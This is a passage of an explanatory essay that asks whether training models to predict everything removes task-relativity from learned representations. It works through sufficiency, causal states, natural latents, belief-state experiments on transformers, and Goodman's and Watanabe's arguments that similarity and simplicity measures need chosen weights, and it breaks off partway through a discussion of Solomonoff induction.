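# Whether predicting everything removes task-relativity from learned representations

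## How the thing to be predicted fixes the simplest adequate representation

In machine learning, a representation is an encoding of inputs, or of states of the world, that keeps some of them distinct and may merge others. A postcode, for example, represents addresses by separating districts and merging the houses within each. In a neural network, the representation of a photograph or a sentence is the vector (a list of numbers) that the network assigns to it. Engineers want representations to be simple, so that later computations have less to handle, and adequate, meaning that they keep all the information needed. What is needed depends on the task, so a postcode is adequate for getting a letter to the right delivery office but not for finding the house.

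Some modern training goals seem much less tied to a particular task. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text, whatever the text is about, and engineers then use the same model for translation, arithmetic or legal summaries. If each narrow task determines its own simplest representation, perhaps the task of predicting everything determines one that serves no task in particular. Such a representation would be relevance-neutral, meaning that nobody would have to choose what to predict, how much each error counts, or what vocabulary to describe the world in.

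The hope of removing task-relativity has a practical motive. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) points out that a representation sufficient for one task can fail on another, and that even one sufficient for every training task may fail on a new task if it keeps as little information as possible. It proposes a generic representation, good for any later task "that might be reasonably expected". Someone still has to judge which tasks are reasonable to expect, and the dispute is roughly about that judgment.

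### What counts as adequate, and what counts as simple

The target of a representation is the variable, or set of variables, that one must be able to predict from it. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) argues that a target is necessary because extracting a relevant summary of data is "not well posed without a suitable definition of relevance". The paper's example is recorded speech. If the target is a transcript, the summary should keep the words and can drop the voice, but if the target is the speaker's identity, a summary of the same recording should keep mostly the voice.

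To compare summaries one needs a unit. The entropy of a variable X,

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x)),

measures in bits how uncertain its value is. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, and eight equally likely outcomes have 3. Entropy also limits storage. By Shannon's source coding theorem, which *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) restates, it is a lower bound on the average length of any code in which no codeword is the beginning of another. The conditional entropy H(Y|Z) is the uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows Z, and the drop from H(Y) to H(Y|Z) is the mutual information I(Z;Y), the number of bits that Z carries about Y.

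Log-loss puts a price on predictions in the same unit. It is minus the log of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened: 1 bit if the predictor gave it probability 1/2, 3 bits for 1/8, close to nothing for 0.99. Now let Z be a representation of an input X, and let Y be the target. A predictor with access only to Z can do no better on average than H(Y|Z), while one with access to all of X can get down to H(Y|X). The difference,

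H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X) = I(X;Y) − I(Z;Y),

is the excess loss, the cost of having the representation instead of the input.

A representation is sufficient for a target when this excess is zero. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, write the condition as I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). The input itself always satisfies this condition, as *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning* (2025) notes, so a representation can be sufficient without simplifying anything. A simplest adequate representation must therefore also be minimal, meaning that it keeps the fewest distinctions of any sufficient representation. Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun (2023), in *To Compress or Not to Compress*, describe it as the one that induces the coarsest sufficient partition of the inputs. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) adds that any further irreversible processing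 of it loses information about the target.

*Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2000) describes how to find the simplest adequate representation by merging two inputs exactly when they give the same probability to every value of the target. The resulting groups predict the target as well as the full input does, and they have the lowest entropy of all groupings that do so. Achille and Soatto observe that any one-to-one relabelling of the groups preserves both sufficiency and minimality. The target therefore determines which inputs a minimal representation distinguishes, but not the distances between their vectors.

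### A world of three bits

A simple example is a world that contains a single object, which is a circle or a square, red or blue, and on the left or on the right. Three independent fair coin tosses decide its shape, color and position, so the world has eight equally likely states and 3 bits of entropy. The object counts as a match if it is a red circle or a blue square. The recipe then gives the following.

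| Target | Groups in the minimal sufficient representation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | circles; squares | 1 bit |
| Whether shape and colour match | red circles and blue squares; blue circles and red squares | 1 bit |
| Shape, colour and position | each of the eight states alone | 3 bits |

The first two representations are equally simple, and neither helps predict the other's target. Someone who knows only that the object is a circle still faces even odds on whether its colour matches. Their average log-loss on that question is 1 bit, the same as with no representation, while with the full input it would be zero.

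The same example shows how far a change of target can reach. Achille and Soatto define a nuisance as a variable that affects the input but is independent of the target. With matching as the target, shape is a nuisance by this definition, although it was the whole of the first target. (So is colour. Only the two together settle whether they match.)

One also cannot choose between these representations by counting bits until the question to be answered is fixed. Eight states can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. Each split takes 1 bit to record, and each is the minimal sufficient representation for a yes-or-no question, namely whether the state is in the first of its two groups.

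The third row is the relevant one for predicting everything. Its representation suffices for every question about the state of this world, including the first two, but it is not minimal for either of those. It merges no states, and it is simple only in the sense that no simpler representation would suffice for its own target.

Most distributions have no exact minimal sufficient statistic, according to Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun. Strict sufficiency can also require distinctions that barely improve prediction. Suppose half of the inputs are circles, a quarter are red squares and a quarter are blue squares, and the target is whether a lamp lights. It lights 10% of the time for circles, 90% for red squares and 91% for blue squares. Strict sufficiency requires separate groups for red and blue squares, which raises the entropy of the representation from 1 bit to 1.5 bits but saves only about one ten-thousandth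 of a bit of log-loss per prediction.

The information bottleneck, a method proposed by Tishby and colleagues, gives up some prediction in exchange for a more compressed representation. It minimises I(Z;X) − β I(Z;Y), where β is the weight on each bit of predictive information. The method merges the two kinds of square when β is 100 and keeps them apart when β is 10,000. Shalizi and Crutchfield call both the form of this trade-off and the value of β "ad hoc choices", which seems fair, because somebody has to decide how much prediction to give up as well as choose the target. Sevetlidis (2026) proves in *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* that the minimal representation also depends on the loss, even when the target and the data stay the same.

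### Three ways of training without labels

In the examples so far, a person named the target. A self-supervised objective trains a model without human labels. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which the model withholds or corrupts part of its input and learns to predict that part from the rest. The discussion below uses three versions of this pattern.

Language models are usually trained to predict the next token, a fixed unit of text such as a word or piece of a word. Given any opening stretch of a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and training lowers the log-loss on the token that did. As *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) explains, repeating this prediction token by token gives a probability for every whole sequence, so a model with the right probabilities at each step would have the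 right distribution over entire texts.

Masked reconstruction hides parts of the input and trains the model to restore them. *Machine Learning* (2025) gives the example of BERT, a language model that receives a sequence of words with some blanked out and is trained to recover the originals. *Lifelong Representations* (2026) explains that, for images, a masked autoencoder encodes the visible patches and a small second network reconstructs the hidden ones.

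Contrastive learning starts from views, which are altered versions of an input, such as two different crops of one photograph. Training pulls the vectors of two views of the same image together and pushes the vectors of different images apart. A common loss, in the form that Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun give, is

−log [ exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)) / Σₖ exp(f(x)·f(xₖ)) ],

where f(x) is the vector for one view, x⁺ is its partner and the sum runs over the candidates in the batch. This is again a log-loss. The model has to pick the true partner out of a line-up.

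### The claim as an argument

With these definitions in hand, the case for relevance-neutrality comes to three premises and a conclusion.

1. Which adequate representation is simplest is relative to a target.
2. Broad self-supervised training has no chosen target.
3. Different models trained in this way arrive at the same representation, or nearly so.
4. Therefore, the representation they arrive at is relevance-neutral.

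Each premise needs testing, and so does each step of the reasoning.

The three-bit world is enough to establish Premise 1 for the notion of simplicity used here. The premise also has support among people who design representations. *Constrained latent state modeling* (Quellec, 2026) lists minimality among the properties one may ask of a representation and still concludes that meaningfulness is "application-relative rather than universal". *Algorithmic Simplicity and Relevance* (Dessalles, 2011) reverses the order and derives relevance from simplicity, but relevance remains relative to the observer. On its account, a situation is relevant to people if it is simpler to describe than to generate, and the length of a description depends on what the observer already knows.

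Premise 2 is more doubtful. Nobody labelled the data, but Lao (2026) argues in *Position* that the absence of labels does not imply the absence of human supervision, because people decide which images to take and collect, and because training objectives carry assumptions about which variations to ignore. Two label-free objectives in the toy world support his second point. In the first, a model must restore the object's hidden colour from its shape and position. The three bits are independent, so the best prediction is even odds, and the minimal sufficient representation merges all the inputs and keeps 0 bits. In the second, the model is trained contrastively on pairs of views that share shape and position but have freshly drawn colours. Shape and position help to find the partner and colour does not, so the minimal representation keeps 2 bits. *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*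 (Luthra, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) describes a realistic counterpart, in which a model trained on recoloured face images might preserve whether a person is smiling but lose the hair colour.

Next-token prediction over an enormous range of text may differ from these narrow objectives, as a defender could argue, but it can also be written as a collection of narrow tasks. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) treats each context as a separate task, which is to give the distribution of the next token after that context in each state of the world. It draws the contexts with the frequencies they have in training. On this description, broad prediction still has a target, which is a very large set of tasks weighted by how often their contexts occur in training.

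Premise 3 is an empirical claim. Its best-known statement is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), who conjecture that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Researchers have measured growing similarity between models, but *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cautions that the apparent convergence depends crucially on the similarity measure used.

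Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion does not follow without further argument, because models can agree for reasons unrelated to neutrality. If two laboratories train models on much the same web pages with the same loss, the models share whatever emphasis the pages and the loss contain, and comparing the models cannot reveal it.

The first two premises are also in tension. If simplicity is relative to a target, then training with no target would single out no simplest representation, and the models would have nothing to converge on. The defender must therefore take premise 2 to mean that broad training does have a target, but one so inclusive that nobody needed to choose it. Whether any target is that inclusive depends on what "everything" covers.

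## What "predicting everything" can mean

If broad training has a target so inclusive that nobody had to choose it, that target must be "everything" in some sense. "Everything" could mean at least four things here. The representation might have to reconstruct the whole input, predict the whole future from the past, support every decision anyone could face about some unknown, or keep the information that several parts of the world each reveal. These requirements select different representations, and for some data the last one selects none.

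### Giving back the whole input

The most literal reading takes the input itself as the target. Zero excess loss then means H(X|Z) = 0, so the representation determines the exact input. No two inputs can share a representation, so only lossless codes are sufficient. A zip file, for example, is usually shorter than the original because it uses short codes for common patterns, but two different documents never produce the same zip file. The full representation of the three-bit world likewise keeps every input distinct.

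Most of a lossless code's length also goes to whatever is least predictable. A record of 1,000 fair coin flips takes 1,000 bits on average, even with the best code, while 1,000 alternating zeros and ones take only a few. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, raise the same problem with Kolmogorov–Chaitin complexity, the length of the shortest program that reproduces an object exactly. It is highest for random sequences and makes no allowance for noise. Trained models show a milder version of the problem. Quellec observes that reconstruction objectives tend to preserve all observable variability, including noise and the conditions of data acquisition.

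This reading does avoid choosing a purpose, then, but it does so by simplifying nothing.

### Predicting the future from the past

A forecaster does not need the whole record. Computational mechanics, a theory of patterns in sequences that Crutchfield and Karl Young began in the late 1980s, works out exactly how much of it to keep. Take a process that emits one symbol at each time step, and treat two pasts as equivalent when they give the same probabilities to every possible future:

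past ~ past′ exactly when P(future | past) = P(future | past′).

These groups of pasts are the causal states of the process. They come from the merging recipe described earlier, with the past as the input and the entire future as the target. Shalizi and Crutchfield write that causal states "record every difference (about the past) that makes a difference (to the future)".

That recipe already gives full accuracy at the lowest entropy. The two authors also prove that the result is unique: any equally good predictor with the same entropy is the causal states under other names. If a rival grouping puts together pasts from two different causal states, its forecast for that group has to mix two different distributions. The mixture is more uncertain than the two distributions are on average, so the rival predicts worse. A rival that predicts equally well can therefore only split causal states into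 smaller pieces, which never lowers the entropy. The theorem leaves open how to group pasts of probability zero, which matters for contexts that never occur in training. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) restates the result in the terms used here, as the claim that causal states are minimal sufficient statistics for prediction.

A small process shows what this amounts to in bits. Suppose that a 1 always follows a 0, while after a 1 either symbol comes with probability 1/2. A typical stretch is 1101011101. Only the last symbol matters for the forecast, so there are two causal states, "after a 1" and "after a 0". Let p be the share of time that the process spends in the first. It enters the second only from the first, and does so half of the time, so 1 − p = p/2 and p = 2/3. The entropy of the causal state is

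(2/3) log₂(3/2) + (1/3) log₂ 3 ≈ 0.918 bits.

By comparison, a lossless record of the last ten symbols takes 6.92 bits on average. That is 0.918 bits for the first symbol and two thirds of a bit for each of the other nine.

Now suppose that the recorder takes down a second channel as well, independent of the first.

| Recorded channels | Last ten steps in full | Causal state |
|---|---|---|
| The process alone | 6.92 bits | 0.918 bits |
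| The process and a fair coin flip at each step | 16.92 bits | 0.918 bits |
| The process and a signal that alternates between two values | 7.92 bits | 1.918 bits |

The coin flips add ten bits to the record but nothing to the causal state, because past flips don't help predict future ones. Keeping only what improves forecasts removes the flips without anyone having to label them as noise.

The alternating signal's next value, by contrast, depends on its phase, so a forecaster has to remember the phase, which doubles the number of causal states from two to four. In general, as Shalizi and Crutchfield note, a process with period p has a causal state of log₂ p bits. A counter that cycles through 1,024 values would add 10 bits to the 0.918 bits and take up more than nine tenths of the representation, even if nobody cared about the counter.

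Even what counts as noise depends on which channels are recorded. Suppose one channel shows a fresh fair coin flip at each step, and another shows the same flip one step later. Either channel alone is a sequence of independent coin flips, so it has a single causal state, which stores 0 bits. When both are recorded, the latest flip in the first channel determines the next symbol in the second, so the causal state must store that flip, which takes 1 bit.

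Shalizi and Crutchfield aim to find the patterns in a process "without appealing to a priori assumptions about the process's structure". I think they achieve this for a particular set of measurements. But they take the measurements as given, and mention in passing that these may be "impoverished". *Causal blankets* (2020) adds that when the measurements capture only part of a system, causal states show which variables help predict which others, but are no longer guaranteed to show what would have happened if something had been different.

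Predicting "the future" also involves choosing what to predict. Someone who only needs the next L symbols can merge pasts that differ only in their predictions for later symbols, which gives a simpler representation. Someone who wants to infer the past from the future, as a historian does, may need different groups. Shalizi and Crutchfield show that a process scanned backwards can have different causal states and a different entropy. One can also use the past of one process to predict another, and *Agentic Information Theory* (2025) notes that computational mechanics has an analogous construction for this.

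### Serving every decision about an unknown

People want more from a record than good forecasts. Shalizi and Crutchfield concede that it is not hard to invent tasks on time series for which the best rule of behaviour ignores the causal states. So perhaps "everything" should cover decisions.

In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell compared sources of evidence about an unknown θ by asking whether a decision-maker would do at least as well with the first source as with the second, whatever the options and payoffs. He proved that this holds exactly when one can reproduce the second source by adding random noise to the first, without knowing θ. A summary of some data is Blackwell sufficient for θ when it is as good as the data for every decision about θ. Equivalently, given the summary, the remaining details of the data have the same probabilities whatever θ is.

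Ten flips of a coin of unknown bias can produce 1,024 sequences but only 11 different numbers of heads. Given the number of heads, every order is equally probable whatever the bias, so the order carries no information about the bias. A gambler and a casino inspector can therefore both work from the count, even though they have different things at stake. If a second coin replaces the first after five flips and both biases are unknown, the total is no longer sufficient. Five heads followed by five tails give the same total as ten alternating flips but suggest very different pairs of biases. The simplest sufficient summary is then the number of heads in each half, which has 36 possible combinations.

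This reading therefore removes one kind of choice, because Blackwell sufficiency covers all decisions about the unknown and nobody has to say which of them matter. The summary also has to be more detailed than it might need to be for a single decision. In the earlier example, the lamp lights 90% of the time for red squares and 91% for blue ones. A bet could be worth taking only if the chance of the lamp lighting is above 90.5%, so the summary has to distinguish the two colours, even if nobody ever faces that bet.

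Requiring a summary to serve every decision covers all possible payoffs, but we still have to choose the unknown that those decisions are about. If the unknown is the whole input, the only sufficient summaries are lossless codes. If it is the entire future of a process, the simplest sufficient summary of the past is the causal state, and Shalizi and Crutchfield observe that the optimal rule for predicting indefinitely far ahead uses exactly this state.

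### Keeping what several parts of the world each reveal

Another idea is to let redundancy in the world determine which quantities to represent. For example, any sizeable chunk of a gas at equilibrium gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature. Perhaps any reasonable representation would keep quantities like this, which show up in many places at once.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn this into mathematics. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. A hidden variable Λ is a natural latent when it meets two conditions:

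- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so Λ accounts for everything that connects them.
- Redundancy: each part alone is enough to determine Λ.

Temperature approximately satisfies both, since distant chunks of the gas are nearly independent once one knows the temperature.

Their main theorem is that any variable that satisfies mediation determines any variable that satisfies redundancy. Roughly, a mediator accounts for all the information the two parts share, and a redundant variable contains only shared information. A natural latent is therefore the smallest possible mediator, and two natural latents over the same parts carry the same information. If Alice uses a natural latent, any hidden variables Bob uses will determine hers, as long as his satisfy mediation.

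They also prove the converse. Bob can use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his hidden variable, because each trivially mediates. For Alice's guarantee to cover both cases, her variable must be recoverable from each part alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The theorems tolerate some error. In one worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, records the median, and then repeats this with a second batch of 1,000 flips. The first median misses the redundancy condition by only about 0.058 bits, because the second batch nearly always has the same median. The theorem then bounds the uncertainty about the median, given the bias, at about 0.12 bits.

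This is perhaps the most attractive of the four proposals for a defender of neutrality, because it mentions no payoffs and explains why agents with different internal models might still share concepts. But a natural latent need not exist, as Wentworth and Lorell say. One example is the process in which a 1 always follows a 0, with its past and its future as the two parts. A past that ends in 1 is compatible with every future the process can produce, including those that can follow a 0. So only a constant can be recovered with certainty from both parts, and a constant does not explain how they are connected. The process therefore has causal states, which take 0.918 bits, but no exact natural latent. The alternating signal does have one, because its phase can be recovered from either its past or its future.

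The proposal also depends on how one divides the world. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the two agents can agree on some division into X₁ and X₂, and they call this assumption crucial. A version of the toy world shows why. Two observers look at the same object, and each writes down its shape and colour, which gives four notes.

| How one divides the four notes | Natural latent | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
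| One observer's notes; the other's | shape and colour | 2 bits |
| Both notes on shape; both notes on colour | none beyond a constant | 0 bits |
| One observer's note on colour; the other three notes | colour | 1 bit |

The notes and their probabilities are the same in every row, but the representation changes because the notes are divided differently. Wentworth and Lorell give a less extreme example. For 1,000 rolls of a biased die, their error bound is poor if each roll is a separate part, and they expect a much better one if the parts are the first and last 500 rolls. They usually picture the parts as separated in space or time, and dividing data by location seems less arbitrary than sorting notes. But the theorem does not supply that division either, so the agents still have to.

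### What next-token training encodes

Of these proposals, predicting the future from the past is the closest to how language models are trained. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) began a line of experiments on whether this training produces the corresponding representation.

They used sequences from hidden Markov models, which are processes that move between hidden states and emit a symbol at each move. An observer sees only the symbols, and can do no better than to keep a probability for each hidden state and update these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every symbol. Together, the probabilities form the belief state, which determines the forecast for the entire future. In their account, the belief states that recur in the long run correspond to the causal states of the process. With three hidden states, a belief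 state is three probabilities that sum to one, so one can draw it as a point in a triangle.

The researchers trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most current language models, to predict the next symbol. They then fitted a linear regression from the network's internal vectors to the correct belief states. For one process with three hidden states, the correct beliefs form a fractal in the triangle, and a two-dimensional projection of the network's 64-dimensional vectors closely reproduced it. When the researchers shuffled which belief went with which input, the pattern collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not just an artefact of the regression.

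One of their illustrations shows why training on the next symbol should preserve information about the whole future. A process repeats a 0, a 1 and a coin flip, and an observer arrives at an unknown point in the cycle. After "01", the next symbol must be the coin flip. After "10", the observer cannot tell whether the 1 or the 0 was the flip, and the next symbol again has even odds. But the symbol after that is certain to be a 0 in the first case, and is a 0 only a quarter of the time in the second. A predictor that merges the two cases therefore predicts the next symbol just as well, but predicts the following one less accurately.

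A recurrent network, which carries only a summary from one step to the next, must therefore keep them apart to predict optimally. The paper calls this implication much less obvious for transformers, which can look back at earlier symbols, and tests it on a process that emits two random bits and then a third bit that indicates whether the first two differ. Distances between the network's representations closely followed distances between belief states (R², the share of variation explained, was 0.95) but only loosely followed distances between next-symbol forecasts (0.31). The belief states could be recovered only from all the layers together, not from the last layer or any other single layer, so the representation attributed to a network depends on which layers are examined.

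A regression of this kind can show that a network keeps certain distinctions, but not that it drops the others, since the remaining dimensions may hold almost anything. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on simplification in *Transformers learn factored representations*. They ran five independent processes in parallel and combined the five outputs at each step into a single token, so nothing in the data labeled the five parts. A representation that tracks the joint state varies in 242 dimensions, while one that tracks each part separately needs only 10. During training, the number of dimensions that account for 95% of the variation fell to about ten, and networks large enough to hold the joint representation gave similar results.

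The same experiments also give some evidence against the idea that the data alone determine the representation. When the researchers made the parts depend on one another, a representation that kept them separate lost predictive information. The transformers still learned that representation first and recovered the missing correlations only gradually. So for part of training, what they left out reflected a bias of the network and its training procedure, not the requirements of optimal prediction.

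Later work has moved towards ordinary language models. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) treats belief-state geometry as common to transformers and recurrent networks, and interprets attention, which passes information between positions in a text, as moving information within the space of beliefs. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trained a student model on natural-looking text from a source model steered by a hidden variable. The student never had access to the source model, yet a linear regression on the student's internal vectors recovered a noisier version of the best observer's beliefs.

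In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six open language models without training them further. They gave the models sequences of 20,000 tokens, made of letters such as F, Q and V, drawn from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. Linear regressions on the language models' internal vectors recovered the belief states, with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. The researchers then intervened on the part of the vectors that the regressions had identified. Putting in an unrelated belief made the predictions substantially worse, while interventions that kept the appropriate belief left them about as good as before. The 2024 experiments had not tested whether the network uses the beliefs it encodes.

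The high scores deserve some caution. Balcells and colleagues selected processes that the models could already predict nearly optimally, and the final predictions of the model in their main figures were typically only as accurate as those of a simple forecaster that uses the last three to five symbols. Together, the experiments are still decent evidence that next-token training pushes networks towards the states that optimal forecasting requires. But in every experiment, the researchers chose beforehand which process to forecast and which symbols recorded it.

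### The dilemma, and the best reply to it

Defenders of neutrality face a dilemma. If the target leaves nothing out, the only sufficient representations are lossless codes, so there is no simplification that could be neutral. If the target allows simplification, it leaves something out, and someone or something has to determine what, for example by a set of channels, an unknown, or a division of the world into parts.

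The best reply accepts the second horn but denies that it is serious. Forecasting the future from the past requires an interface with the world, meaning a set of channels through which data arrive, but it doesn't require a purpose. An hourly thermometer record determines what there is to predict, whatever the predictions are used for. A farmer worried about frost and a power company planning for demand would get the same causal states from it, and renaming the symbols wouldn't change those states. On this view, broad training involves a selection only in the sense that every observer has to receive data through some particular set of channels.

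For a fixed interface, causal states don't depend on payoffs or a ranking of tasks, and they discard pure noise without anyone specifying what to discard. A theorem supports this limited claim. But relevance-neutrality, as defined at the outset, meant that nobody would have to choose what to predict, and choosing an interface is making that choice. Adding a counter can make the representation twelve times as large, and adding a delayed copy of the noise can make the noise worth remembering. People also tend to choose sensors, such as thermometers, based on what they care about.

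The reply also holds fully only if the representation has room for every causal state. In the 2024 paper, Shai and colleagues expect that for natural language the space of beliefs would have more dimensions than the network's vectors, so a transformer would have to compress the beliefs and lose some information. Shalizi and Crutchfield imagine a "prediction frontier" of optimal models, each the smallest for its degree of accuracy, but placing a model on it requires first deciding how to combine errors from different channels.

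Suppose a memory can hold either the last symbol of the 0.918-bit process or the phase of the alternating signal, but not both. Keeping the phase reduces log-loss by 1 bit per step, and keeping the last symbol reduces it by about 0.25 bits. If errors in the two channels count equally, it is better to keep the phase. If errors about the first process count five times as much, it is better to keep the last symbol, which gives a weighted reduction of 1.26 bits against 1 for the phase. The interface is the same in both cases and does not include the factor of five.

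## Whether simplicity or similarity can be measured without weights

When a memory is too small for everything that would improve its forecasts, its designer has to drop something, and the factor of five in the last example came from outside the data. To avoid such factors, the designer might merge the most similar states first or use the simplest code. Neither rule mentions a purpose, but both need a measure of similarity or simplicity, and since the 1950s several philosophers and mathematicians have argued that every such measure depends on somebody's view of what is important.

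### Counting shared properties

Satosi Watanabe showed in 1969 that if we measure how alike two things are by counting all the properties they share, a duckling is exactly as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. This result is known as the ugly duckling theorem.

Suppose that every set of objects counts as a property, that of belonging to the set. The three-bit world has eight possible objects, and each is either in a given set or out of it, so there are 2⁸ = 256 properties. For any two different objects, 2⁶ = 64 sets contain both, because each of the other six objects can be included or excluded. Another 64 sets contain neither. Any two objects therefore agree on 128 properties and differ on the other 128. For example, a red circle on the left shares as many properties with a blue square on the right as with a red circle on the right.

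Most of these properties are peculiar. If we ignore the peculiar ones and count only shape, colour and position, the two red circles agree on two properties out of three, while the red circle on the left and the blue square on the right agree on none. This is a useful measure of similarity, but it gives those three properties a positive weight and the rest a weight of zero. Other weights give other results. If all the weight goes to the property of being one of two particular objects, those two become more similar than any other pair. The psychologists Medin, Goldstone and Gentner pointed out in 1993 that a zebra would be more similar to a barber's pole than to a horse if stripes counted for enough.

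The theorem is easy to prove and refutes only the idea that counting properties can work without first selecting which ones to count. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued at length that the distinction between a genuine property, such as colour, and an arbitrary set of objects is less obvious than it looks, which challenges the reply that the selection is easy.

### Grue, and changing the list of variables

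In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Goodman invented the word "grue". It applies to things examined before some future date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, so every one is also grue. Someone who expects the next emeralds to be green has the same evidence as someone who expects them to be grue, but they predict different colours for emeralds first examined after that date.

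Goodman introduced "bleen" to answer the natural objection that grue is a compound of colour and date, whereas green is just a colour. A thing is bleen if it is examined before the date and is blue, or is not examined before it and is green. For someone whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", the definition of "green" must mention the date, because a thing is green if it is grue and examined before the date, or bleen and not examined before it.

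"Match" in the three-bit world has the same logical form as "grue". An object matches if it is a red circle or a blue square, just as a thing is grue if it is early and green or late and blue. We can also define "circle" in terms of "match", since an object is a circle if it is red and matches, or blue and doesn't match. *Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) proves a general theorem that covers both grue and Watanabe's own ugly duckling theorem. *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) draws the lesson for prediction that past data always contain many candidate patterns, so one can extrapolate only after deciding which patterns are worth projecting.

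Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that which things are most alike depends on who is comparing them. At an airport, a spectator may sort luggage by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and the passengers by owner and destination. One could weight each property by its importance, but Goodman called importance "a highly volatile matter, varying with every shift of context and interest".

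We can test whether equal weights are neutral by comparing two codes for a memory that has room for only 2 bits about the three-bit world. One code keeps shape and position, and the other keeps match and position.

| Variables with equal weight | Loss when keeping shape and position | Loss when keeping match and position |
|---|---|---|
| Shape, colour, position | 1/3 bit | 2/3 bit |
| Match, colour, position | 2/3 bit | 1/3 bit |

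In the top row, someone who knows shape and position has to guess only the colour, a loss of 1 bit on one variable out of three. Someone who knows match and position faces even odds on both shape and colour. In the bottom row, the results are reversed. Both lists describe the eight states completely, and both consist of three independent fair coin tosses, so neither is more redundant. The better code changes from one row to the other even though the weights are equal within each row.

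Two other measures treat all descriptions alike, so they can't rank the codes. The first avoids lists altogether and scores each code by its log-loss on the whole state. Both codes then lose 1 bit, as does every other code that sorts the eight states into four pairs, 105 in total. The second gives equal weight to all 35 yes-or-no questions that split the states in half. Each of the 105 codes determines the answer to 3 of these questions, leaves half a bit of uncertainty about 24 and a full bit about 8, for an average loss of 4/7 of a bit.

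### The shortest program

Perhaps the length of a definition can do what counting cannot, provided that the vocabulary is general enough. Algorithmic information theory uses programs for a universal computer, which is one that can run the programs of any other computer if it first receives a suitable emulator. Kolmogorov complexity, the shortest-program length mentioned earlier, depends on which universal computer U runs the programs. Ruffini (2009), in *Reality as simplicity*, writes it for a string x as

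K_U(x) = min { l(p) : U(p) = x },

where l(p) is the length in bits of a program p that prints x and then halts.

A string can have a shorter program in one language than in another, but the invariance theorem limits the difference. For any two universal computers U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

To prove this, we can put a program that makes U emulate V in front of V's shortest program for x. The result is a program for x on U, longer than the original by the length of the emulator. The same argument works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer emulator. Since c doesn't depend on x, it matters less as the data grow more complex. If c is a million bits and the data have a complexity of a trillion bits, the values for the two computers differ by at most one part in a million.

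But this holds only for two computers fixed in advance. Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Solomonoff Induction* that, for a particular string, the difference between two choices of machine can be "literally anything". Suppose that on U the shortest program for a file x takes 100 bits, and the shortest for a file y takes 1,000,000. Another computer, V, prints y when its program is a single 0, and passes everything after an initial 1 on to U. V can still run every program, so it is universal, but on V the complexity of y is 1 bit and that of x is 101. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because an emulator of V has to contain y, which makes c about a million bits. The same construction can put any finite collection of files in any order of complexity, and every comparison made in practice is between finitely many finite things.

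It is reasonable to object that V is a cheat, because emulators between ordinary programming languages are fairly short. If two files differ in complexity by much more than the length of these emulators, all the ordinary languages agree on which file is simpler. This agreement is robust, but only within a family of languages, and V is outside the family only because people find it unnatural. Sterkenburg sees no principled way to single out the most natural machine, and cites Müller (2010), who tried to remove the dependence on machines and concluded that this can't be done completely. Ray Solomonoff, one of the theory's three founders, long considered the dependence a serious flaw and looked for an objective machine. He later accepted the choice of machine as a subjective part of the user's prior information.

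In applied work, analysts make the choice explicitly. *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining* (Galbrun, 2022) surveys methods that find patterns by seeking the shortest description of a dataset. The analyst has to choose a language of patterns and design an encoding, and can assign longer codes to patterns that seem less interesting, though this may bring accusations of "putting your fingers on the scale". Dessalles, who treats the observer as the description machine, ranks American presidents by how many web pages mention them, so Barack Obama's code takes 0 bits and Gerald Ford's takes 3.

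### Does preferring simplicity lead to the truth?

The choice of machine might matter less if a preference for short programs made predictions reliable on every machine. Solomonoff's method of prediction, from 1964, appears to have this property. Feed a universal computer random bits as its program, and ask how likely it is that the output begins with x. *Algorithmic Information Theory* writes this probability as

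M(x) = Σ 2^(−l(p)),

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output starts with x. Short programs contribute the most. To predict the next symbol b, the method divides M(xb) by M(x), so it favours continuations that keep the whole sequence compressible. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that its predictions converge, with probability 1, to the correct probabilities for any source that is "effective", which roughly means that a computer can approximate the source's probabilities. This looks like a justification of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses, since the method prefers simplicity and the method works.

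Sterkenburg rejects this argument. He relies on a theorem by Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2013), which says that Solomonoff's predictors, one for each universal machine, are exactly the mixtures of the form

P(x) = Σ W(S) S(x),

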